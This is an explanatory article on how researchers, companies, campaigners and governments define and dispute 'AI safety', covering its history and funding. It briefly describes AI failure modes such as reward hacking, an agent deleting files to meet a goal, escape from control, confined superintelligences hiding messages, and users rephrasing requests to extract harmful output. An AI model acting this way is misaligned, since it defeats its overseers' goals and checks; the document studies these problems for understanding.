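# What "AI safety" means: how researchers, campaigners, companies and governments define the term and dispute it

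## The main meanings of "AI safety" and who uses them

"AI safety" refers to research, company practice and public policy that aim to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. People disagree about which harms it covers. Some use it to mean preventing human extinction. Others apply it to any harm an AI system might do, or treat it as a branch of the safety engineering already used for aircraft and nuclear plants. In discussions of chatbots, it often means only that the product behaves acceptably. Nerlich's *AI safety* (2024) tracked the phrase in a news database and found that English-language coverage rose sharply soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In June 2024, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* compared the term to "election integrity", which everyone claims to support but defines differently.

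Some people would use "AI safety" for a test of whether a chatbot could help novices make a dangerous pathogen, but not for an audit of racial bias in a model that an employer uses to rank job applicants, although both look for harm from an AI system. In the pathogen study, a researcher might give the chatbot to one group of people with no training in biology and only a search engine to another, then measure how much further the chatbot group gets. In the hiring audit, a researcher might submit pairs of applications that match in everything except signs of the applicant's race, then compare the scores.

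The British government drew roughly the same line in February 2025, when it announced in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the state institute for testing advanced AI would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) write that researchers also often treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal to AI safety or outside it. They suspect that many of these researchers would still accept a definition broad enough to include that work.

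### Four meanings

**Preventing existential or catastrophic risk.** An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, which need not threaten humanity's survival. The central worry is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. If such a system pursued goals that conflict with human ones, people might lose the ability to correct it or switch it off. Much of the research therefore concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals or values its makers or users intend. Neither term has a settled definition. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, defines AGI as AI that does most cognitive work as well as humans, while the *International AI Safety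 Report 2026*, which governments initiated at a summit in 2023, requires all or almost all cognitive tasks. The same report leaves open whose values an aligned system should follow, and lists developers, users, particular communities and society as a whole as candidates. This meaning excludes the hiring audit and includes the pathogen study, though the study fits less neatly than one might expect because the danger is misuse by a person. A chatbot that helps a terrorist is doing what its user intends, so better alignment with users would not remove that danger.

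**Preventing any harm from AI.** Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Both of our researchers qualify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, is almost as broad. Its priorities range from pandemic-scale weapons and loss of control over AI systems to sexual abuse imagery, "nudification" tools and chatbots that reinforce a vulnerable user's harmful beliefs. Nerlich reports a worry that a phrase covering everything from nuclear weapons to privacy to workforce skills will end up meaning nothing. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) narrows the term to *unintended* harm and distinguishes it from AI security, which means protecting AI systems from attackers and, in recent government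 usage, also countering criminal or hostile uses of them. Read strictly, that definition reverses the opening example: a hiring model that discriminates without anyone intending it is a safety problem, and a chatbot used by a would-be poisoner is a security problem.

**Engineering assurance.** In safety science, the discipline behind aviation and nuclear safety, "safe" means free from unacceptable risk of harm in a stated setting. Engineers list the hazards, estimate the risk of each, decide how much risk is acceptable, put controls in place and keep monitoring the system. They often present the result as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and it urges AI companies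 to follow the older practice more closely. Work on a safety case is supposed to begin with the design and continue until the system goes out of service. In the paper's example, manufacturers test aircraft propellers against bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its designers made throughout the process, and crash-free tests are only part of the case. AI developers, the paper argues, tend to claim that a finished model is safe because tests have found nothing dangerous. On the engineering view, it also makes little sense to call a model safe without specifying its use. The hiring model might be acceptable as an aid to a recruiter who reads every application but unacceptable as an automatic filter.

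**Acceptable behaviour in a consumer product.** Here "safety" describes what a chatbot will and will not produce for its user. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and test whether users can get round the restrictions. In a typical test, someone asks for hate speech or for instructions to make a dangerous compound. The concern has recently widened from single answers to long relationships between users and chatbots. The 2026 Singapore document recommends real-world trials of effects on mental health, with a cautious and gradual release like that of a new medicine. Acceptable behaviour in a chatbot is weak evidence that it is safe in the other senses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes extract harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into steps. It adds that when a company publishes a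 model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), others can remove the safeguards fairly easily. This meaning also largely leaves out systems that are not chatbots, such as the hiring model.

### The parties

Several people have tried to map the groups in this argument. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (September 2023) counted three camps. Justen gives a later and fuller map in *A guide to the AI tribes*, a talk for journalists new to the subject. He is well informed but close to one camp, since he discloses that his employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that is one of the main players. The groups overlap, and members of each disagree among themselves.

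Existential-risk researchers did the most to associate "AI safety" with preventing catastrophe. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces their ideas to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects any superintelligence built by current methods to escape control and kill everyone. Many of these researchers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Its members first focused on global poverty and later ranked AI among the most pressing problems, reasoning that extinction would also prevent all future lives. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, made AI risk an official grant area in 2016. The group grew after 2022, when prominent computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it, and Justen observes that its concerns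 now include job loss, child safety and the concentration of power in a few companies.

Campaigners for a pause share the same fear, but to them safety means not building superhuman AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called on all laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months, and Yudkowsky replied that a pause was not enough. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI (Kaste, 2025).

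Frontier companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are building frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Which models count therefore changes as the technology advances. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) records that the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England used the term for models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the term by capability, with no threshold of computing power, but adds specialised models and the agents and robots that run on frontier models. The heads of all three companies signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The companies also sell chatbots to the public, which gives them a commercial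 reason to care about safety in the product sense. Existential-risk researchers disagree about Anthropic in particular. Some consider it hypocritical for advancing the technology it warns about, while others see it as the cautious competitor that can do the necessary research and raise the alarm.

AI ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions, and ask who bears them. Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Joy Buolamwini are among the best known. Several researchers in the field objected strongly to the pause letter. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, they argued that it gave too much attention to speculative risks and disregarded harms that the AI industry was already causing. The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* also argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages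 investment, weakens the case for regulation and lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), some critics accused notable signatories of trying to shut out their competitors for financial gain.

Opponents of regulation make a similar accusation. They include "effective accelerationists", who want AI progress to go faster, the investor Marc Andreessen, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. According to Justen, they fear that large companies will use safety rhetoric to obtain rules that crush start-ups and freely available models, that governments will use the same rules to control people, and that delay will lead to deaths that better technology could have prevented. Both they and the ethics researchers suspect that "safety" protects incumbents, but the ethics researchers generally want more regulation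 as a result, while the accelerationists want less.

Safety engineers are less vocal in the debate. Feakins and colleagues object mostly to method. They think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice that made it useful.

Governments have used the phrase in nearly all of these ways, sometimes within one institution. The British institute that set bias aside in 2025 started in 2023 with a remit that, according to The Independent, ranged from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has used the phrase in a way that hardly fits any of the four meanings. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, he wrote that for his country and the Global South AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and he listed fair access to computing power and data among the essentials.

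### What depends on the word

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the dispute is about more than vocabulary, because the boundaries of a field influence what its members read, whom they work with and whom outsiders take for experts. The effect is clearest in funding. A foundation with an "AI safety" programme must decide whether someone who audits hiring systems may apply, and its answer will depend on how it defines the term.

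The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, because evidence is thinnest there, and leaves those four subjects to other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. It does not suggest that bias is unimportant, but a minister who reads only this report on AI safety will find sections on biological weapons, cyberattacks and the labour market, and none devoted to bias.

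The meaning of "AI safety" also determines which tests an institute runs, as the British announcement showed, and what a law covers. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American texts. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document from 2022, placed discrimination and independent audits under the heading of safe and effective systems. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, addressed certain models that might cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model could satisfy either text and fail the other. SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered our hiring model, however badly it treated applicants.

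Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a notion loose enough for different communities to cooperate around without agreeing on what it is. He does not conclude that everyone should adopt one definition. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI could put civil rights, labour disruption and biosecurity under one heading partly because the term is so loose. That looseness can also hide a choice, as in Wang's example of American restrictions on chip exports to China. Officials can present the restrictions as a safety measure even though the rivalry behind them may add to the danger.

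### The evidence on each side

Some of these disputes are about facts, and they need different kinds of evidence. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* says that "AI safety" once meant practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase. Dated texts can show who is right, though an early use may not have been common. Funding records can show who paid for work under the name, but they seldom show whether a grant changed what a researcher believed. Company statements are good evidence of how a company wants the public to understand its work, but not of its motives.

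Conceptual argument can expose what a definition leaves out or where it contradicts itself, but not how people actually use the term. Counts of publications come closer to practice. *Mind the Gap!* analyses a large body of papers to see how far safety and ethics researchers work apart, though the result of any such count depends on how the papers are classified. Interviews and surveys let people explain what they mean, but they cover only those who respond. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) draws on 93 survey responses and 17 interviews, all with researchers in AI safety and ethics, so it offers little evidence about the public. Laws and the remits of government bodies show which meaning has gained legal force or a budget, which may depend more on who was in office than on who had the better argument.

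## Historical texts: how the phrase arose and was broadened

Old documents give some support to both ITPro Today's account of the phrase, which begins with practical problems, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini's, which begins with catastrophe. From about 1990, engineers and computer scientists studied how to make the AI programs of their day safe, mostly without using the phrase "AI safety". Around 2000, a small circle of futurists began worrying about machines far more intelligent than people, and one of them was using the phrase in writing by 2003. The two concerns did not come to share the name until the mid-2010s.

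### Expert systems and software agents

Expert systems were programs that applied the knowledge of human specialists to tasks such as medical diagnosis. In *Safe expert systems*, Fox (1990) described a growing fear that these programs would make "catastrophic errors" and, worse, cause catastrophes that nobody could explain afterwards. John Fox worked on medical AI at a British cancer charity, and he had in mind catastrophes in hospitals, factories and military operations. In a 1989 report, a committee under Margaret Boden had already raised the question of restricting unsupervised systems in safety-critical work. Fox wanted systems that could show their goals, data and assumptions to a skilled supervisor, who could overrule them.

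Robertson (1997) introduced a journal issue on the same subject in *Guest Editorial*. Robertson wrote that whether a system creates a safety problem depends on where people use it, which any safety engineer would accept. Contributors to the issue also asked how anyone could argue that a neural network was safe when it might receive inputs unlike those in its training. Machine learning researchers returned to that problem in 2016.

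Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, gave "safe" a mathematical definition. They imagined a software agent with orders to bring disk use below 90%, which it does by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up. To prevent this, the user gives the agent a list of conditions it must not disturb. Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the agent's j-th action. A plan of n actions respects a condition C if, for every instance of C (every file, say) and every j from 1 to n:

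if W₀ ⊨ C, then Wⱼ ⊨ C

The symbol ⊨ means that the description on the left entails the statement on the right. The formula therefore requires that a condition that held at the start still holds after each step. The agent does not have to repair what was already wrong, so if it is told to keep a person's files private, it can ignore one that was already public. Weld and Etzioni called an agent safe if it guarantees to respect every such condition, even when ordered to break one. In the disk example, it must back up the file first or refuse to delete it. The guarantee holds only if the agent knows the initial state completely, nothing else changes the world and every action has predictable effects. These assumptions seldom all hold outside a computer, and they sometimes fail inside one.

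In April 2001 Fox was still raising the subject on an AI mailing list. Under the heading *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, he recommended a book he and Subrata Das had written about AI in hazardous applications.

### Friendly AI and an early use of the phrase

Two months later Eliezer Yudkowsky published a near-book-length treatment of a different danger. His term was "Friendly AI", which he was already using in a mailing-list message of October 2000. That year he had helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The original name refers to the singularity, a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes too fast to comprehend.

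Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined "Friendly AI" as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by systems able to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He thought such systems might quickly improve themselves far beyond human intelligence. He therefore ruled out any solution that relied on the AI being limited or believing something false, and he assumed that people could not restrain it by force. In one of his examples, an AI sets out to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and converts the whole solar system into computing equipment, killing everyone. People immediately recognise this as unfriendly. He argued that if designers could build an AI that fully understood the judgement behind that reaction, they might not need to compromise between making it useful and making it harmless.

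The definition required a machine to be beneficial as well as harmless. Some of Yudkowsky's allies later complained that "safety" no longer included benefit.

Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines, thought the proposal ignored politics. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) argued that companies would build AIs that valued profit and governments would build AIs that valued power, whatever individual researchers wanted. He argued that only a public movement and a government agency with the power to enforce rules could produce "safe AI". In the dispute that followed, he wrote that "the proper domain for ensuring AI safety is the AI's values", rather than its internal reasoning. The sentence survives as a quotation in Durant Schoon's reply of 14 May 2003.

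This is good evidence for Harding and Kirk-Giannini's account, since it uses the exact phrase, has a clear date and is about superintelligence. It does not show that Hibbard invented the phrase, because "AI" and "safety" are common words that many people could have combined independently. An older example may well turn up.

### The claim that Yampolskiy coined it

According to UofL News' *Q&A* (2024), published by the University of Louisville, the university's computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy coined "AI safety" in a 2011 publication. The Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* (2025) repeats the claim and adds that he presented the paper at a conference in Thessaloniki. But Hibbard's sentence is eight years older, and the paper itself is much better evidence that Yampolskiy coined "AI Safety Engineering" than that he coined "AI safety". In the printed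 version, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), he proposed "a new field we will term 'AI Safety Engineering'", but he also wrote that "AI safety research" already had common themes and suggested that advocacy by the Singularity Institute might explain why AI safety had begun to appear in mainstream publications.

Yampolskiy criticised machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that make moral decisions. He complained that most papers in the field argued over which moral theory to install, although people disagree too much about morality for any one code to satisfy everyone. He also argued that a machine that behaved as morally as humans do would have the same lapses. He wanted machines that were "inherently safe and law abiding", and he began with confinement. In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each needing three years of work, and no reason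 to prefer either. He argued that the scientist could safely ask a confined superintelligence which to test first, because a person could find the answer without help and the reply needs only one bit, which makes it hard to hide a message. He also wanted review boards to identify research that might lead to AGI, so that funders or governments could restrict it.

Yampolskiy's grand challenge was to develop a self-improving system that could prove its own safety at every generation. He acknowledged that a single bug would void the guarantee. Although this work was called "engineering", it had little in common with aviation or nuclear practice, where some risk is acceptable.

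A later version moved closer to Yudkowsky, restating much of Friendly AI under a name that sounded like a branch of engineering. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, issued by the Singularity Institute, Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, an associate of the institute, called for systems with "human-friendly values that they provably retain". In 2011 Yampolskiy had quoted with approval the economist Robin Hanson's view that law-abiding robots would be good enough, whatever they valued. The new paper rejected that view for superintelligences, because they would have no reason to fear punishment by a weaker state, and treated confinement as a stopgap.

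It is hard to credit any one person with popularising the phrase "AI safety", as distinct from coining it. Yampolskiy tried to popularise it by urging readers to start journals and conferences on AI safety. His longer phrase, "artificial intelligence safety engineering", did find users. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) was a contribution to the First International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering, although the workshop's organisers could have arrived at the name themselves.

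MIRI was also applying the shorter phrase to other people's work. In September 2014 its director, Luke Muehlhauser, published *John Fox on AI safety*, an interview in which he said that Fox, a medical researcher, had spent many years studying "AI safety issues". Fox replied mostly about medicine. He thought that software suppliers had a duty of care, but that in practice safety "always takes a back seat", and that AI would probably need regulation like that of the drug industry. He also thought that more autonomous medical systems were starting to raise some of the same questions as the singularity. The interview covered both traditions under the heading "AI safety" before the date that participants usually give for the broadening.

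### Puerto Rico and "Concrete Problems"

Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes the attention the book received, together with rapid progress in neural networks, as a rallying cry for researchers and funders. In 2015, a conference in Puerto Rico and an open letter on artificial intelligence brought the subject closer to the mainstream, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, a wiki page. The Future of Life Institute organised both, and Musk funded related research.

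The letter's slogan was "robust and beneficial". A robust system keeps working as intended when conditions change, which is an ordinary engineering goal. The signatories wrote of reaping AI's benefits "while avoiding the potential pitfalls", and a companion document on research priorities covered a range of topics, including accidents. A researcher could therefore sign without believing that machines might exterminate humanity. Because the slogan did not contain the word "safety", the letter did more to make the concern respectable than to spread the phrase "AI safety".

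*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, did the most to popularize the phrase. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote it while working at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. (Dario Amodei later co-founded Anthropic.) They wrote about accidents, meaning "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design a working AI system badly. They noted in passing that reducing the risk of accidents was "often referred to as 'AI safety' in public discussions", so they evidently thought the term was already familiar.

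"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" identified five problems and illustrated each with a fictional robot that cleans an office. Two arise when designers give a system the wrong objective. The robot may cause a *negative side effect*, such as knocking over a vase because that is the quickest way to the mess. It may also engage in *reward hacking*. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it can switch off its own vision. The third problem, *scalable oversight*, arises when the designers know what they want but checking for it takes too long to do often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but nobody has time to rule on every object. The last two problems concern learning. *Safe exploration* means trying new mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. *Robustness to distributional shift* means coping with a place unlike the one where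 the robot trained. It might have learned on a factory floor to use harsh chemicals that would ruin an office, or it might try to wash an office pet with soap because it has never seen one before.

The vase example resembles Weld and Etzioni's deleted file, and Amodei and colleagues cited their paper. But Weld and Etzioni's user had to list in advance what the agent must not disturb, and a real office contains too many things to list. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the environment. The obvious candidate is to penalise the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the present state of the world and the initial one, but a robot with that penalty would resist every change, including changes that other people make. Designers could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that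 suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not being passive. Another idea was to penalise influence, using a measure of how precisely an agent's actions control its future. Under that measure, however, a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the agent can only press it or not.

None of these proposals worked as it stood, which was part of the paper's appeal because it gave machine learning researchers well-defined failures to fix, described in their own vocabulary and with suggested experiments. One experiment was to train a speech recognition system to detect when noise or an unfamiliar accent was making it unreliable. Amodei and colleagues wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" of superintelligence to discuss accidents, and that doing so could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They briefly described MIRI and Bostrom's institute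 as part of the "futurist community", whose work they called more philosophical. A researcher could now publish on AI safety without taking any position on extinction. That probably explains much of the term's spread, although the text is evidence only that the paper made the term easy to adopt, not of why each person adopted it.

The research the paper recommended was supposed to help with both short-term and long-term risks and to remain useful as systems grew more powerful, so the paper did not break with the futurists. It broadened the term towards engineering much more than towards ethics, and did not extend it to all harm. An unintentionally biased hiring model would seem to fit the definition of an accident, yet the paper listed fairness as a related problem, along with privacy, security and the misuse of AI to attack people. The authors said these topics were urgent and overlapped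 with their own.

Other writers soon broadened the phrase too. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, applied it to failures of narrow, existing systems as well as to general AI. The older meaning remained in use. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) still defined the field as work on long-term risks from AGI, then named "Concrete Problems" as the field's landmark paper.

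### Krueger's account of the motive

David Krueger, a member of the existential-risk community and a founding research director of the British AI institute, thinks the broadening was deliberate. Krueger (2026), in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, writes that the community adopted "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an effort to "legitimize" work on existential risk by bringing in problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and cites "Concrete Problems" as an example. He considers the effort a partial success. Yarin Gal, who directed research at the institute with him, accepted "AI safety" as a description of his own work but not "AI existential safety". Krueger says the longer term became popular as a way to counter the dilution that had seemed useful a few years earlier.

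His account is good evidence of how some insiders understood the word, and his story about Gal is direct evidence that the broad label could include someone who declined the narrow one. He also quotes his 2021 doctoral thesis, where he wrote that "AI alignment" had recently overtaken "AI safety" as the name for technical work on existential risk. Because he wrote this at the time, it is better evidence of a change in usage than what he remembers now.

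Motive is much harder to establish. Krueger was not an author of the 2016 paper, and he presents the motive as his interpretation ("what I view as"). He also has a stake in the matter, having co-written a 2020 paper on "human existential safety" with Andrew Critch. The interview with Fox shows that MIRI used the broad sense in 2014, and Fox's work shows that the practical problems were not a recent invention added for respectability. Most importantly, Amodei and colleagues gave a public reason for avoiding talk of superintelligence, which was that it lacked precision. People who believed this would have written much the same paper as people who wanted a respectable cover for their fears, and the same people could have had both reasons. Krueger's recollection ten years later cannot settle the question, though letters, drafts or testimony from those who chose the wording might.

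### Alignment, AGI safety and existential safety

Once "AI safety" had broadened to include problems with things like cleaning robots, people mainly concerned about extinction needed other names. For a while they spoke of "long-term" and "short-term" safety. Krueger disliked these terms because they grouped AI ethics with crash prevention, though the two fields had little in common, and because they implied that the danger of extinction was far away.

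"Alignment" was at first a more exact name for the technical problem, but writers soon used it in different senses. Some meant everything needed to make advanced AI turn out well. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", meant only getting a system to try to do what its operators want, which he eventually called "intent alignment" to avoid confusion. Industry researchers also apply the word to making chatbots more helpful. People involved at the time disagree about whether "alignment" began as a new name for existential-risk work or had a separate origin.

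Burden and colleagues use "existential safety" to mean preventing AI from posing risks to humanity that are morally at least as serious as extinction. Alignment is only part of this, because the risks they count also include the deliberate misuse of advanced AI and the chance that AI in weapons and sensors might destabilise nuclear deterrence. The Future of Life Institute has also used the label. In its profile of Roman Yampolskiy, who supposedly invented the term "AI safety", it asks why he cares about "AI Existential Safety".

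The term "AGI safety" narrows the discussion to one kind of system, excluding driverless cars and cleaning robots. Its defenders see this work as part of a larger project to build AGI that is both safe and beneficial.

Some people who fear extinction object to any phrase containing the word "safety". They want AI to make the long-run future go extremely well, and survival is only the first requirement. A laboratory could build an AGI too weak to accomplish anything important, call it safe and leave the real problem unsolved. They also think the word attracts people who would never accept a risk, however large the benefit, whereas ordinary engineers weigh safety against other aims. Some follow Yudkowsky in using a standard that can sound bizarre, calling an AGI safe if deploying it carried no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. They reason that anyone who could make a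 powerful and useful system meet that standard would have solved most of the alignment problem, and could then reduce the danger much further.

Krueger thinks "AI safety" is once again shorthand for existential safety, though it also covers a larger set of concerns. A researcher recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

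## Funding records: how donors and laboratories became linked to the term

Krueger says existential-risk researchers adopted the term "AI safety" in about 2015. Donors first offered mainstream academics money to work on the subject that same year. Over the next seven years, an overlapping group of donors funded research institutes, then OpenAI, then Anthropic. The money included both grants, which donors don't get back, and equity investments, which buy part of a company and pay off if it does well. People who argue about who "funded AI safety" often add the two together. Companies also pay for safety work out of their own budgets, and outsiders rarely learn how much.

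### Musk's gift and the grants of 2015

On 15 January 2015 Elon Musk committed $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which had just held its conference in Puerto Rico. Most of the money was for technical research and the rest for fields such as economics, law and policy, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk and had Musk as an adviser. Musk took the open letter that prompted the gift as a call for safety, though the letter's slogan did not contain the word. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said. The institute repeated his remark when it announced the grants in Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015).

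Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that about 300 teams and individuals applied for a total of about $100 million. A panel picked 37 projects, to which the institute planned to give about $7 million. Musk's donation covered up to $6 million of this round, but the institute had to distribute it evenly over three years, which made shorter projects awkward to fund. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so the panel could fund all the proposals it considered strongest.

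The winners worked in different fields. Three teams studied how AI systems might learn people's preferences by watching them. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI worked on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, Michael Webb of Stanford on the economic effects of AI, and Heather Roff on human control of weapons. Tom Dietterich, then president of the main American association of AI researchers, wanted learning systems to notice when they could not cope with a new situation. Amodei and colleagues put the same problem on their list a year later. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), institutes at Oxford and Cambridge shared £1 million for policy and technical research, and Oxford's part was expected to make its Future of Humanity Institute the largest institute in the world working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human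 machines. None of the projects that the Future of Life Institute highlighted concerned discrimination.

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute described its grants as a programme for "keeping AI robust and beneficial". Its archive now lists them as the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* (Future of Life Institute), which makes the field look more settled than it was. Some applicants complained that they could not tell which kinds of research were eligible. Open Philanthropy also noted that deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. It suspected that pressure to keep budgets under $100,000 had deterred strong proposals from leading institutions.

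### Open Philanthropy and the OpenAI board seat

Open Philanthropy's money came mostly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. It justified the grant mainly by the influence that came with it. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee the laboratory's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) states that the grant "is not an investment" and that the funder held no equity.

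OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy to fund safety research, and Open Philanthropy offered general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. At the time, most of OpenAI's work went into advancing the state of the art. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within about twenty years, a leading laboratory would probably have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks. It also wanted safety research to gain "legitimacy" and safety researchers to have better careers. On the same page, it defined "AI safety" as "work toward reducing potential risks from advanced AI". That definition is wider than alignment because it covers misuse as well as accidents, but it leaves out our hiring model unless someone counts the model as advanced.

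The page also discloses that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei had also helped review the first-round applications in 2015, and Christiano had led one of the winning projects.

Critics objected to the grant within weeks. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the money was too little to matter much to OpenAI, so the laboratory must have gained recognition as a safety venture instead. He was guessing at motive, though Open Philanthropy's references to legitimacy give the guess some support. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records that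 in October 2017 MIRI, which only studied the risks, received $3.75 million over three years, one eighth of OpenAI's grant.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that the organization had worked for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" and now advised many donors. The other donors had given more than $300 million by then, mostly for global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The change may therefore have done little to widen the group paying for AI safety. The new website also replaced the single public database of grants with a selection for each fund, which will make totals harder to check.

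### Investments in Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and, with others, founded Anthropic in 2021, which called itself "an AI safety and research company" from the start. Anthropic (2021) announced its first large investment round, of $124 million, that May. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, led the round, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, took part. The next round, in 2022, raised $580 million. Anthropic said at the time that Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led it and that his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested.

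These were purchases of shares. Moskovitz bought his as an investor, separately from his foundation's grants, and would have profited had he kept the shares. In 2025 he and Tuna moved the stake to a non-profit organisation so that they would not gain personally, according to a spokesperson's statement repeated in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

Anthropic said openly that the money would pay for more powerful systems. Dario Amodei said in 2021 that the company wanted to make advances that would let it build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". The company treats such work as a contribution to safety.

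### Gebru's argument

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020, when she lost her job after refusing to take her name off a paper critical of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned (Time). On 30 November 2022, within weeks of FTX's bankruptcy, she published the best-known attack on the funding behind the term, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Wired, 2022).

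Gebru argued that effective altruists feared extinction by AGI and that a handful of billionaires paid people to work on the problem. She named Musk, Tallinn, Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, Peter Thiel, Ben Delo and Vitalik Buterin. They funded institutes, think tanks, university groups, recruitment grants for students, courses on AI safety at places like Stanford, and prizes for researchers. One workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, advertised $100,000 in awards for the best papers and named Bankman-Fried's charity, the FTX Future Fund, as its sponsor. "Research priorities follow the funding", Gebru wrote. In her account, the donors thought AGI was probably inevitable and wanted it to be beneficial, so companies such as OpenAI set out to build it. She argued that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 then started a race for ever larger models, which spread disinformation and hateful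 text and harmed already marginalised people most.

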